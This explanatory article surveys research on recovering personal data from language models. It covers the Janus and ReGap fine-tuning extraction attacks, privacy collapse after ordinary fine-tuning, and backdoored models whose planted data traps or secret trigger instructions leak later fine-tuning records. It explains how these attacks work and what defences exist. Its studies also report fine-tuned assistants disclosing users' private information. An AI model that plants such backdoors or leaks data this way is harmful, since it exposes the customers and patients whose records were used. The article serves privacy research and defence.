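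Together with Janus, this leaves little doubt that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text that a chat model does not normally output. But Janus lets an attacker pick a person and ask for their address, whereas Nasr and colleagues prompted their fine-tuned models with random snippets of Wikipedia and collected whatever came out. Phone numbers or email addresses appeared in only three outputs from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and two from GPT-4. In separate tests they recovered particular passages, but they needed to have the beginning of the text already.

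OpenAI patched the word-repetition attack. The researchers expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to stop without significant changes to the service, because text completion is a normal thing for a customer to want.

### Would today's checks stop it?

Hosted fine-tuning services have more checks now than the researchers found in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft both test the fine-tuned model, and Microsoft also screens the customer's file before training.

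A file check might well miss Janus, since ten names with work addresses look like part of a staff directory. Chen and colleagues recommended strict screening of customers' files, but noted that an early filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning failed when people mixed the suspicious examples with many irrelevant ones. Testing the fine-tuned model is more likely to catch the attack, provided that the test includes requests for named people's contact details. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Janus against the current checks, so it is unknown how well they would work.

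When OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, the method used in the New York Times case will no longer be available there. Other companies still offer fine-tuning, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without any checks.

Ordinary chatbots are also still inconsistent in refusing requests for personal information. EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI declined to give out a home address, at least at first, while Grok would give one out. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), the reporter got an old address and phone number from an unmodified ChatGPT. Many chatbots can now search the web, so answers like these don't show that a model has memorised anything.

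### ReGap, which needs no genuine addresses

Janus requires a few correct pairs to start. In October 2026, *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues) presented ReGap, which instead uses a model's own answers, including wrong ones.

The ReGap experiments also used Enron email addresses. Six small open-weight models were each trained on 3,000 name–address pairs, and then on Wikipedia text to make the addresses harder to obtain. One hundred of the pairs were set aside as targets. ReGap first asks the model for people's addresses, collecting up to six answers per name and discarding any that don't look like an address. It then keeps the 50 answers to which the model gave the highest probability and trains an adapter on them, without checking whether any are correct.

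ReGap ranks the answers using the probability the model assigned to each token of an address. Each answer's score is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens, so a lower score means a more confident answer. For example, a three-token address with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.34, while one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 1.47. ReGap would rank the first address higher, although a confident answer can be wrong.

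The table gives the number of correct addresses out of 100. Figures after training are averages of three runs, so they may not be whole numbers.

| Model | Before | Trained on its own answers, chosen at random | Trained with ReGap | Trained on 50 genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
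| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 66.0 (under different conditions) |

ReGap added between 6 and 21 correct addresses per hundred. It did nearly as well as training on genuine pairs on the two larger GPT-2 models, but much worse on OPT-1.3B. Choosing the model's most confident answers helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others, such as Qwen3-1.7B, where it gained less than one address over choosing at random.

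It may seem strange that training on unverified answers about some people should improve answers about others. Li and colleagues explain it through the direction in which training moves the weights. Let *g*_S be the direction in which the error on the selected answers rises fastest, and *g*_T the same for the correct target addresses. Training takes a small step of size *η* against *g*_S. The resulting change in the error on the targets is at most

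−*η* (*g*_T · *g*_S) + ½ *βη*² |*g*_S|²,

where *β* limits how sharply the error can curve. The product *g*_T · *g*_S is positive when the two directions broadly agree. If the agreement is strong enough to outweigh the second term, training on the selected answers also reduces the error on the targets, even if no name or address appears in both sets.

The researchers measured this agreement on GPT-2 Medium using an earlier version of their selection rule. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the selected answers scored 0.63, random answers 0.03 and genuine pairs 0.81. The researchers needed the correct addresses, which an attacker would not have, to calculate these scores.

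### The model that never saw the targets

The email addresses in this experiment are easy to guess from the names because the researchers derived the names from the addresses, turning alice.smith into Alice Smith, for example. A model that has learned to reverse this rule can get some addresses right even for people who were not in its training data.

To measure this effect, the researchers trained another GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left out the 100 target pairs. Before any adaptation, this model still got 13 of the 100 addresses right, and these must have been guesses. They then added the adapters they had trained for the first model to this one, without retraining them.

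| GPT-2 Medium | Before the adapter | With the adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen the targets in training | 42 | 63 | 21 |
| Had never seen the targets | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The adapters did not improve the second model. They should have if they had merely taught the model to follow the address pattern better, or if they had contained the target addresses themselves. They could have contained some, because the first model sometimes produced a correct target address, which could then end up among the 50 training examples. As a rough estimate, guessing explains 13 of the 63 correct answers, and the other 50 depended on having seen the targets.

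The control is imperfect because the researchers had trained the adapters to work with the first model's weights, and adapters can lose some of their effect on a different model for reasons unrelated to memory. Running all of ReGap again on the second model would have been a fairer test.

Li and colleagues also repeated ReGap using only invented names that belonged to nobody in the training data or among the targets, which avoided the problem of correct answers slipping into the training examples. None of the 1,500 generated answers, including the 150 selected for training, contained a target address. GPT-2 Medium still rose from 42 to 57.3, and GPT-2 Large from 55 to 69. Shuffling the names so that they no longer matched the answers did not change GPT-2 Medium's average result, but replacing them with a generic request eliminated the gain. Training the adapter evidently required examples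 of answering a name with an address, but not true facts about anyone.

Earlier memorization was not enough for ReGap to recover addresses either. The researchers gave invented people random 12-character addresses, which cannot be guessed from a name, and trained GPT-2 Medium on the pairs. The model then gave the correct address for 95 of the 100 targets. After the Wikipedia training it gave only one correctly, and ReGap did not change that number. The results for addresses outside Enron were almost as weak. An earlier, three-round version of ReGap raised the score only from 46 to 46.7, while genuine pairs raised it to 80.7.

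These results fit a mixture of memory and guessing. A model may retain part of what it learned about a person, such as which company they worked for or whether their address uses a full first name, and fill in the rest from the pattern. Fine-tuning would then help it combine the two. A random string has no pattern to fill in, so a partial memory of it is not enough to recover it. This is one possible interpretation, and Li and colleagues do not claim that any individual memory survives intact in the weights. The model may also have forgotten the random addresses more completely, since only one was still accessible before ReGap, compared with 42 in the main test.

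### How much "leaked" data is guesswork?

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies have mistaken guesses for memorisation. It proposes counting a correct answer as evidence of memorisation only when the prompt doesn't reveal most of that answer.

They measure this with an overlap score: the longest run of characters that the answer shares with the prompt, divided by the length of the answer. For an email address, they calculate it separately for the parts before and after the @ sign and take an average weighted by length. They ignore punctuation and endings such as ".com". Suppose the prompt is "name: John Smith, email:" and the correct answer is john.smith@enron.com. All nine letters of "johnsmith" appear in the prompt, so the first part scores 1. The second part, "enron", shares no more than one letter in a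 row with the prompt and scores 1/5. The whole address scores

(9 × 1 + 5 × 0.2) / 14 ≈ 0.71.

The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Because the models' training data is public, the researchers could check whose details it contained. They first prompted each model with the text immediately before an address in that data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the addresses correctly, with an average overlap of 0.90 for those addresses and 0.50 for the ones it missed. When the prompt contained only a name, the success rate fell to 0.06%, and most of the correct answers were Gmail addresses made from the person's name.

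They also tested 16,826 cases in which the address did not appear in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model got these addresses right about as often as the ones it had trained on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that correct answers came mostly from memory. The researchers repeated some of the tests with Enron emails and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and again found that the correct answers had high overlap scores.

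This argument has limits. A high overlap score shows that a model could have guessed an address, but the model might still have memorised it. A few correct answers also had very little overlap. The largest model completed one English phone number with a score of 0.20 and one Swedish number with 0.33, which is difficult to explain by guessing. Such cases are a very small share of the total, but each may expose a real person's number.

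*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models recall personal details rather than guess them. The researchers took English web text containing email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and translated the passages leading up to them into four languages. Models could still complete some of the details. That alone is weak evidence of recall, because a translation usually keeps the names from which a model could guess. But success dropped sharply when the researchers reworded the passages, even in English. Rewording should matter much less if the model were guessing from a name, unless the new wording also removed other clues.

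The objection of Luo and colleagues weakens the most striking Janus figures. The 35.19% success rate on GPT-2 depends heavily on Enron's naming rule. The 69.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 80% in the New York Times case have no control to separate memory from guessing. Asking the fine-tuned model for the addresses of employees who joined after its training data ended would have shown how well it could guess. The objection doesn't explain the social security numbers, or the difference between 63 and 13 in the ReGap control.

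The findings also conflict less than they appear to. Luo and colleagues studied models whose training data included each address somewhere in a huge collection of web pages, and they did not test fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained small models directly on 3,000 pairs shortly before trying to recover them. Even without an adapter, the model trained on the targets produced 42 of them, while the model that had not been trained on them produced 13. A model can therefore memorise a short list it was trained on intensively, yet retain almost nothing about an address that appeared once on the web. The ReGap experiment more closely resembles a company fine-tuning a model on its customer records, which is covered later.

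A correctly guessed email address can be as unwelcome to its owner as a memorised one, since a stranger can use either to contact them. A developer could remove a memorised address by retraining the model without it, but deleting every record of a person won't stop a model from working out their address from their name. However, a guessed address reveals little that a stranger couldn't have worked out from the address format on a colleague's business card.

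### Old emails and small models

All the ReGap results come from models with at most about 4 billion weights, tested on a hundred targets at a time. The Enron addresses are more than two decades old, and the company no longer exists. In the GPT-2 and ReGap experiments, the researchers themselves put the personal data into the models and then made it harder to reach, which may not match what happens when a large commercial model is trained. Using ReGap requires access to the probabilities behind a model's answers and the ability to train an adapter. Anyone with the weights has both, but Li and colleagues have not tried the method through a restricted hosted service.

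ReGap also had almost no effect after the model was explicitly trained to unlearn the target answers. After moderate unlearning, the model still gave 71.0 out of 100 addresses correctly when simply asked, and ReGap raised that to 71.3. After stronger unlearning, the number stayed at 32. The researchers tried only one unlearning method on one model, and other work has found that fine-tuning can bring unlearned knowledge back.

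## Ordinary fine-tuning that makes assistants disclose private information

Janus and ReGap fine-tune a model to recover personal data. Most companies that fine-tune an assistant want other things, such as friendlier replies or quicker customer support. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that this kind of training can still make an assistant more likely to disclose private information. The company may neither intend nor notice this change. The information at risk is what the assistant reads while it works, such as emails, calendars and notes from earlier conversations, so disclosure could harm the company's users and the people they write about.

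### When sharing information is a breach

Contextual privacy is the norm that information shared in one setting should not flow into another where it does not belong. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of John, who asks an assistant to help him email his manager. John is thinking of changing jobs, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter. The assistant may read the calendar, but it should not mention the lunch. If John had talked about his plans in a meeting his manager attended, mentioning them could be fine.

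Whether sharing information is a breach depends on what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, and how or on what terms it is shared. A filter that looks for phone numbers or medical terms can't judge this, because the same fact may be harmless in one email and damaging in another.

Goel and colleagues define privacy collapse by two conditions. After fine-tuning, the model must leak more often in sensitive situations:

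average of [*P*_after(leak) − *P*_before(leak)] > *τ*,

while its scores on standard tests of ability and safety stay about the same:

|score_after − score_before| ≤ *ε*.

Here *P* is the probability that the model discloses something it shouldn't, *τ* is a threshold above zero, and *ε* is a small allowance. If a model leaked in 10% of situations before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, the first difference would be 30 percentage points. The second condition excludes models that the training has simply damaged. The researchers set no values for *τ* or *ε*, so the definition doesn't specify how much extra leakage counts as a collapse.

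### The office-assistant experiment

To test whether helpfulness itself causes the problem, Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 3,000 office-assistant requests, each with two answers that complete the task equally well. In the cautious answer, the assistant asks before using information from elsewhere, such as old emails or files, while in the proactive answer it uses that information without asking. In one example, a user asks for a reminder of their last appointment. Both answers give the doctor's name, the date and the time, but the proactive one also mentions that the user had been discussing back pain and says the assistant has found some articles about it.

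The researchers trained one copy of each of six models on the proactive answers and another on the cautious ones, then tested all the copies on tasks unlike the training examples. One test collection, PrivacyLens by Shao and colleagues, has 493 scenarios like John's. In the other, CIMemories, the assistant has more than a hundred stored facts about an invented person and must write a message, for instance to a landlord, using only the facts the recipient needs. Goel and colleagues used 100 of its scenarios.

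Proactive training cut the models' PrivacyLens scores by an average of 70.2% relative to their starting scores, and GPT-4o-mini's by 98.1%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After cautious examples | After proactive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 82.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 79.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
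| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 65.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 82.0 | 50.5 |

Goel and colleagues report that the cautious examples had an effect of less than 1.5%, but in relative terms these scores fell by about 14% for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3 8B and 17% for GPT-4o. Even cautious examples may therefore weaken privacy somewhat, though they did far less harm than the proactive ones in every model and none to GPT-4.1.

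The average fall on CIMemories was only about 15%. In one scenario, a woman with a suspended professional licence asks the assistant to write to her team lead and request a different project. The original GPT-4.1 mentioned changes in her work schedule, while the version trained on proactive answers referred to "the licensing situation".

### What a yes-or-no test can show

The gap between 70% and 15% is probably due largely to how the researchers used PrivacyLens. They showed the model a scenario and had it answer "Yes" or "No" to whether including the sensitive information in the message was acceptable. Because every scenario describes a breach, the correct answer is always "No".

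Goel and colleagues describe the lowest scores as near-random, but guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.6%, choosing "No" in about 8 of the 493 scenarios, which looks more like a strong tendency to answer "Yes". The proactive examples could easily teach this tendency, since they reward acting without permission. A model that always answered "Yes" would score zero even if it could still distinguish private from harmless information in other ways. Adding scenarios in which sharing is acceptable would show whether the model had also lost that ability.

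Answers to such questions also poorly predict what a model does when it writes the message itself. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well on the questions but leaked private information in 25.68% of the scenarios when it had to act, even when told to protect privacy. After fine-tuning, a model could instead say "Yes" more often than it leaks.

CIMemories is closer to real use because the model writes a complete message. Its weakness is that Goel and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-nano, to grade the messages. Two people checked 30 of the messages and agreed with each other on 93.3% of them. The researchers say GPT-5-nano agreed with these people in most cases, but give no figure.

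The proactive examples also may not have been entirely innocent. Goel and colleagues say the examples contain no explicit privacy violations, but they instructed GPT-4o-mini to write an answer that "crosses boundaries", to present this as personalisation or efficiency, and to note which privacy norm the answer broke. A company is unlikely to write such instructions, but it might well collect similar answers from an assistant that users liked.

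### Empathy, customer support and debugging code

Stronger evidence for an accidental effect comes from datasets that other people assembled for ordinary purposes. Goel and colleagues took 3,000 examples from each of these and used them to train two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training examples | Fall for GPT-4o-mini | Fall for GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
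| The same, with users' demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details added | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Customer support on Twitter | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code with added debugging messages | 20.2% | 18.8% |

These are relative falls on the PrivacyLens questions. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the empathetic conversations lowered its score from about 84% correct to 64%. In one scenario, a bank manager asks for notes on savings growth for his son's school project, and a GPT-4o model trained on these conversations agrees to include a named customer's balance of more than $500,000. Fine-tuning on primary-school mathematics problems had almost no effect (1.7%), so fine-tuning alone isn't enough to cause the fall.

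The added personal details had nothing to do with the conversations, and the assistant never misused them in the training examples. The code is even stranger because it involves no people. The researchers had a language model rewrite ordinary programs so that they constantly printed the values of their internal variables, which programmers do to find errors. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned to treat whatever is available as fit to display. To support this, they would need to compare the results with training on the same programs without the extra printing, but they report only the version with it.

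Standard safety tests did not detect the change. Scores on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2% for the models trained on empathetic and customer-support conversations, and their scores on common-sense questions stayed level or improved. A model can refuse every malicious task and still put someone's diagnosis in a routine email, because the request to write the email is legitimate. Goel and colleagues trained the GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and could use them afterwards, so any checks the service ran did not block the models.

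The researchers did not report these safety and ability scores for the models trained on proactive answers. The second condition of their definition is therefore established for falls of around 20%, but not for the largest ones.

Someone could also plant the weakness deliberately. Goel and colleagues trained models to act proactively only when a request began with a certain marker, and cautiously otherwise. The models leaked more private information when the marker was present, but behaved normally without it. Hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its maker chose is called a backdoor. A company that tested the model without the marker would not find it.

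### The last layers, and possible repairs

To look for the cause, the researchers used 50 PrivacyLens scenarios to compare Llama 3 8B before and after proactive training. They estimated which answer each version favoured at each layer. In the original model, the estimates favoured neither answer in the early layers and the private answer near the end. In the fine-tuned model, they favoured neither answer for more layers, then favoured disclosure.

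They also calculated the direction that separates private from leaky answers in the model's internal activity, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusals. The directions before and after fine-tuning diverged sharply from about layer 25. Their similarity, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite), reached −0.75 in the last layer. The equivalent direction for common-sense questions hardly changed. Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's representation of privacy in particular. But a model settles on its answer in the last layers, so a new tendency to choose "Yes" could produce much the same pattern.

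The analysis led to a useful remedy. The researchers scored each training example by how far it pointed away from the private direction. Conversations about personal feelings, including one about claustrophobia on a crowded train, scored worst, while an exchange about smartwatch icons scored much better. Removing the worst-scoring tenth of the empathetic examples and retraining reduced the fall from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

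Mixing in cautious examples helped less. When they made up half of the training set, GPT-4o-mini's score still fell by 65%, compared with 98.1% without them. Goel and colleagues also want developers to add contextual privacy to their safety tests. A company has to test for the problem to discover it, but can then return to the original model and retrain it with better examples.

Pushing a model's internal activity back towards privacy can increase leakage. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that adding a single privacy direction to Llama 3.1 increased leakage on one test from 24.1% to 47.4%. Separate directions for the different elements of a situation, such as the recipient, worked much better for most models.

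### Related findings from 2026

No one seems to have exactly repeated the office-assistant experiment on current models, but the closest independent study found a similar effect without relying on yes-or-no questions. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models on 1,000 examples in which sharing was appropriate, such as giving research data to other scientists. They then asked the models about cases where sharing requires permission, such as sharing an app's user data. Another model graded 0.2% to 2.4% of the answers as clearly inappropriate before the training and 11.9% to 31.2% after it. Results on three broader safety tests showed almost no change.

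Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the training and test questions producing similar activity inside the model, so that behaviour learned for one carries over to the other. They suspect that Goel and colleagues found a special case of the same effect. Bakman and colleagues had made the effect more likely by writing test questions that resembled the training ones, but rewording the questions reduced the effect without eliminating it. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training set did not reliably help, whereas 50 examples of good answers about user data brought the models back to their original level. A company can use this remedy only if it guesses in advance where its assistant will go wrong.

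Goel and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on sample answers. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Their agent answered questions by combining a company's private documents with web searches, while an observer who saw only the searches tried to infer the company's secrets. Rewarding success at the task raised the share of question chains solved from 48.7% to 59.3%, but it also raised the share that leaked from 34.0% to 51.8%. With an added penalty for searches that revealed private information, the agent solved 58.1% of chains and leaked in 6.5%. The secrets were invented business figures, not personal data, but the result shows that training can make an agent more capable without making it leak more.

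Newer models leak private information even before a customer fine-tunes them. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had models write the final message in PrivacyLens scenarios, and GPT-5.5 leaked in 39.8% of them. That figure may be too high, because the list of sensitive items came from a small model from early 2024 and sometimes includes what the recipient requested, such as the medical history a fertility clinic needs for a consultation.

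GPT-5.5's rate on CIMemories was 2.6%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites rates of up to 69% for leading models in the benchmark's original study. Models have probably improved, but the 2.6% may be too low, because the original labels are not public and Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 itself decide which facts were private.

Tamber and colleagues also trained small models using 599 people's judgements of which messages leaked private information. This reduced one model's PrivacyLens leakage rate from 49.3% to 38.3% and made it slightly more helpful, but another model's rate fell only from 54.0% to 51.9%. Leakage can also fall because a model has become less useful. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), safety training reduced the leakage rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 38% to 32%, but the model's answers became less helpful, and the rate among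 its helpful answers hardly changed. A company can't tell from either result whether the protection would survive its own fine-tuning.

### Names in hospital letters

In the cases so far, the assistant leaked private information that was in its context. Fine-tuning can also store personal details in the model's weights. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens when the details appear only in the training inputs and never in the answers the model learns to write.

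The researchers used 26,306 discharge letters from a university hospital in Munich to train models to write each patient's follow-up plan. They masked all the personal details they had detected in the plans. To test for memorisation, they gave a model the 50 tokens before a name in a letter and checked whether it continued with that name. In an easier version of the test, they also supplied the name's initial. Someone with an anonymised copy of the letters could prompt a model in the same way.

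The table shows results for the smallest Llama 3.2 model, with the number of different names in brackets. The figures after fine-tuning are averages of five runs.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 1 (1) | 0.8 (0.8) |
| Correct name, first letter supplied | 25 (15) | 45.6 (14.0) |
| Any name from the letters, first letter supplied | 9,638 (3,974) | 9,835 (3,640) |

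The original model had never seen these private letters, so its correct answers must be guesses or names it picked up from the surrounding text. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of correct answers in the easier test but did not increase the number of different names the model recovered. In the last row, the averages before and after fine-tuning are nearly the same. A prompt that posed as a data-recovery task drew 18,232 different names from the fine-tuned model in one run, only slightly more than the 17,780 the original model produced.

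Larger models gave mixed results. With the first letter supplied, correct answers rose from 40 to 57 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights but fell from 83 to 48 for one with 8 billion. Szep and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the smallest model more confident in the true names. The model may have memorised them, or it may have become better at predicting names in hospital letters generally. Testing it on letters left out of training would help to show which explanation is right.

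The researchers compared several ways of reducing the risk. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence training and adds random noise, lowered the average in the easier test from 45.6 to 27.3, close to the original model's 25. The smallest model lost little of its skill at writing follow-up plans. Training the 8-billion-weight model to prefer text with the names masked worked better, reducing its correct answers from 48 to 3, though its plans became somewhat worse. Another method, which discouraged memorisation during fine-tuning, backfired on the smallest model, which then gave 6,841 correct answers.

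A hospital could also mask the names in the letters before training, since a follow-up plan rarely depends on them. It would first have to find every name, and Szep and colleagues needed fixed search rules, repeated passes by a language model and a manual review to find the personal details in their letters.

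## Tampered models that reveal the data later used to fine-tune them

If the models in the hospital experiment memorised patients' names, they did so by accident. But a publisher can also deliberately tamper with a model before releasing it, so that the model stores the records a company later trains it on and the publisher can recover them.

An attacker tampers with a model and uploads it. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private records, and puts the result online as a chatbot or publishes the new weights. The attacker then recovers some of the records by sending the chatbot messages or reading the weights. Training on a machine with no internet connection does not prevent this, because the data leaves inside the finished model.

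The people exposed are the customers, patients or staff of the company that fine-tunes the model, whereas the GPT-3.5 Turbo case concerned data that the original developer had collected. The attacker need not be a well-known laboratory, because anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, including an altered copy of somebody else's.

### A trap that closes after one record

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a publisher can set up a model's weights to keep copies of individual records later used to fine-tune it. Earlier attacks targeted federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. A dishonest server can read private data from a single update. Feng and Tramèr's attacker sees only the final model, after thousands of updates.

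Their method uses a simple unit found in many neural networks. The unit multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and a further number called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

*h* = max(0, **w** · **x** + *b*).

Here **x** is the record, written as a list of numbers, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is the bias. Let *g* be the rate at which the model's error rises as *h* rises. If a single record makes the output positive, a training step of size *η* changes the weights by −*ηg***x** and the bias by −*ηg*. Dividing one change by the other gives the record back:

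(−*ηg***x**) / (−*ηg*) = **x**.

Suppose the record is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and *ηg* is 0.3. The weights change by (−0.06, −0.21, −0.15) and the bias by −0.3, and dividing the weight changes by the bias change returns the record. The publisher chose the starting values, so it needs only the finished weights to work out both changes.

Training on later records would normally alter this copy, so the unit must stop updating once it has stored a record. The training step that stores **x** also lowers the unit's total for any other record **x**′ by *ηg*(**x** · **x**′ + 1). If every input value lies between 0 and 1, then **x** · **x**′ + 1 is at least 1. A large positive *g* therefore makes the total negative for all other records, so the unit outputs zero and further training doesn't change it. Feng and Tramèr call such a unit a data trap.

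The recovery can fail, although they describe it as having "a guaranteed success". They tested models that sort inputs into categories, and a trap closes only if the model puts the captured record in the wrong category. The attacker amplifies the trap's signal until the model's choice is practically random, so with *C* categories the trap closes with probability 1 − 1/*C*, which is 90% for ten categories and 99.9% for a thousand. A small image model with 64 well-adjusted traps and ten categories should therefore capture about 58 pictures. If two records set off a trap in the same step, the attacker gets a blend of them. The attacker can thus expect to recover a few dozen records from a dataset, but cannot be sure whose they will be.

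Feng and Tramèr also built traps into two larger models, BERT, which processes text, and ViT, which processes images. They recovered recognisable grey versions of photographs and nearly perfect copies of short questions. The tampering reduced both models' accuracy, and the reported results come from runs in which the traps did not ruin the training. These attacks need the fine-tuned weights, so a company that keeps its weights private is much safer. An attacker without the weights could recover a picture from one small image model with fewer than 10,000 queries, but only by entering arbitrary numbers, which a chatbot does not allow.

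More recent work has removed some of these limits. Feng and Tramèr left adapters for later study, and *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering data from adapter training on a tampered model. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a federated-learning backdoor that leaves the model's normal calculations unchanged, so a drop in accuracy is not a reliable warning sign. In theory, this backdoor has room for a few thousand records.

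### What this means for differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the hospital study tested as a protection, has an exact definition. Take any two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record, and any set *S* of possible trained models. The training method is differentially private if

*P*(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × *P*(result from *D*′ is in *S*) + *δ*,

where *δ* is a very small allowance. A low *ε* means that an observer can hardly tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. At *ε* = 0.5, the record can make an outcome at most about 1.6 times as likely (ignoring *δ*), but at *ε* = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000. According to *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), the framework is the current "golden standard" for privacy. The usual training method caps each record's influence on every update and then adds carefully measured noise.

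The proof behind differentially private training assumes the worst case, in which one weight changes only if the target record is present and the attacker sees every update. Many practitioners thought real attackers would learn far less, so they accepted weaker guarantees, with *ε* above 8. Feng and Tramèr built image models that create this worst case by making a single unit respond strongly to the target record and to nothing else. By querying the finished model, they could detect the record's presence almost as well as the theory permits.

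The guarantee of differential privacy still holds when a model has been tampered with. But a company that picks a weak privacy setting because it expects less leakage in practice than the proven limit may be wrong if it does not trust the model's publisher.

### Stealing queries through a chatbot

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, needed only the fine-tuned model's answers to extract queries, the users' side of each example, from the fine-tuning data. In a company's support logs, customers write the queries, so these probably contain most of the personal details.

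Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it on the publisher's own data to respond to a secret instruction. The instruction includes an opening word, and the model learns to reply with a query from its training data that begins with that word, or to reply that there is none. After a company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it output the company's queries instead. This works because the model has learned to repeat whatever queries it was trained on, and the fine-tuning does not remove that behavior.

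The experiments covered four open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. The "private" data for each was 5,000 examples from a public dataset, either general instructions or a mixture that included financial questions. Almost none of these queries appeared in the publisher's own training data. In the most successful realistic test, where the attacker had to guess the opening words, the model reproduced 76.3% of the queries exactly.

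The opening words are easy to guess because people start their questions in similar ways. The 50 most common openings in public datasets covered 88.5% of the general instructions and 96.4% of the financial set. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 answers for each opening word that seemed to work, for a total of up to 100,000 answers from 50 words.

The 94.9% figure, for the largest model, is closer to an upper limit. In that case, the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with each, and collected 200 answers for every query in the dataset, or a million answers for 5,000 queries.

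The next table shows how much the tampering contributed. The researchers gave each model a genuine opening word, took ten answers and scored them against the real queries. The score is twice the length of the matching opening stretch, divided by the combined length of the query and the answer. If both have 20 tokens and share the first 15, the score is 2 × 15 / 40, or 75%. The table gives the best score out of ten, averaged over the opening words.

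| Model | General data, untampered | General data, tampered | Financial data, untampered | Financial data, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

Within each model family, the larger model leaked more. Untampered models can leak too. In one test of Qwen2.5 7B, the untampered version reproduced 9.1% of the queries exactly, and the tampered version reproduced 39.6%.

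An untampered model may have memorised just as many queries, but it has learned to write like an assistant and seldom produces a user's words. The researchers compared the words each model put after "Please" with what it had learned about users' queries. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the gap was 0.61 for the untampered model and 0.11 for the tampered one.

A real attacker would have trouble telling genuine queries from invented ones, which these percentages don't reflect. The researchers had the dataset and could check each answer, but an attacker would see only a mixture of the two. Answers that recur are more likely to be genuine, but recurrence is only a rough guide.

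### Training on answers alone

The theft depends on whether the fine-tuning software trains the model to predict queries as well as answers, a setting that many companies may never have thought about. The software joins each query and its answer into one text, has the model predict the text token by token, and calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. If the loss covers the query, the model learns to predict the customer's words and may memorise them. Otherwise, the model still reads the query but learns only to produce the answer.

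Zhang and colleagues tested the second setting on the tampered Qwen2.5 7B. The best-of-ten score fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, lower than for an untampered model trained on both parts. Training on answers alone therefore prevents this attack. It would not protect personal details that appear in the answers, such as a clinic's reply that repeats a patient's symptoms. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether answers could be stolen.

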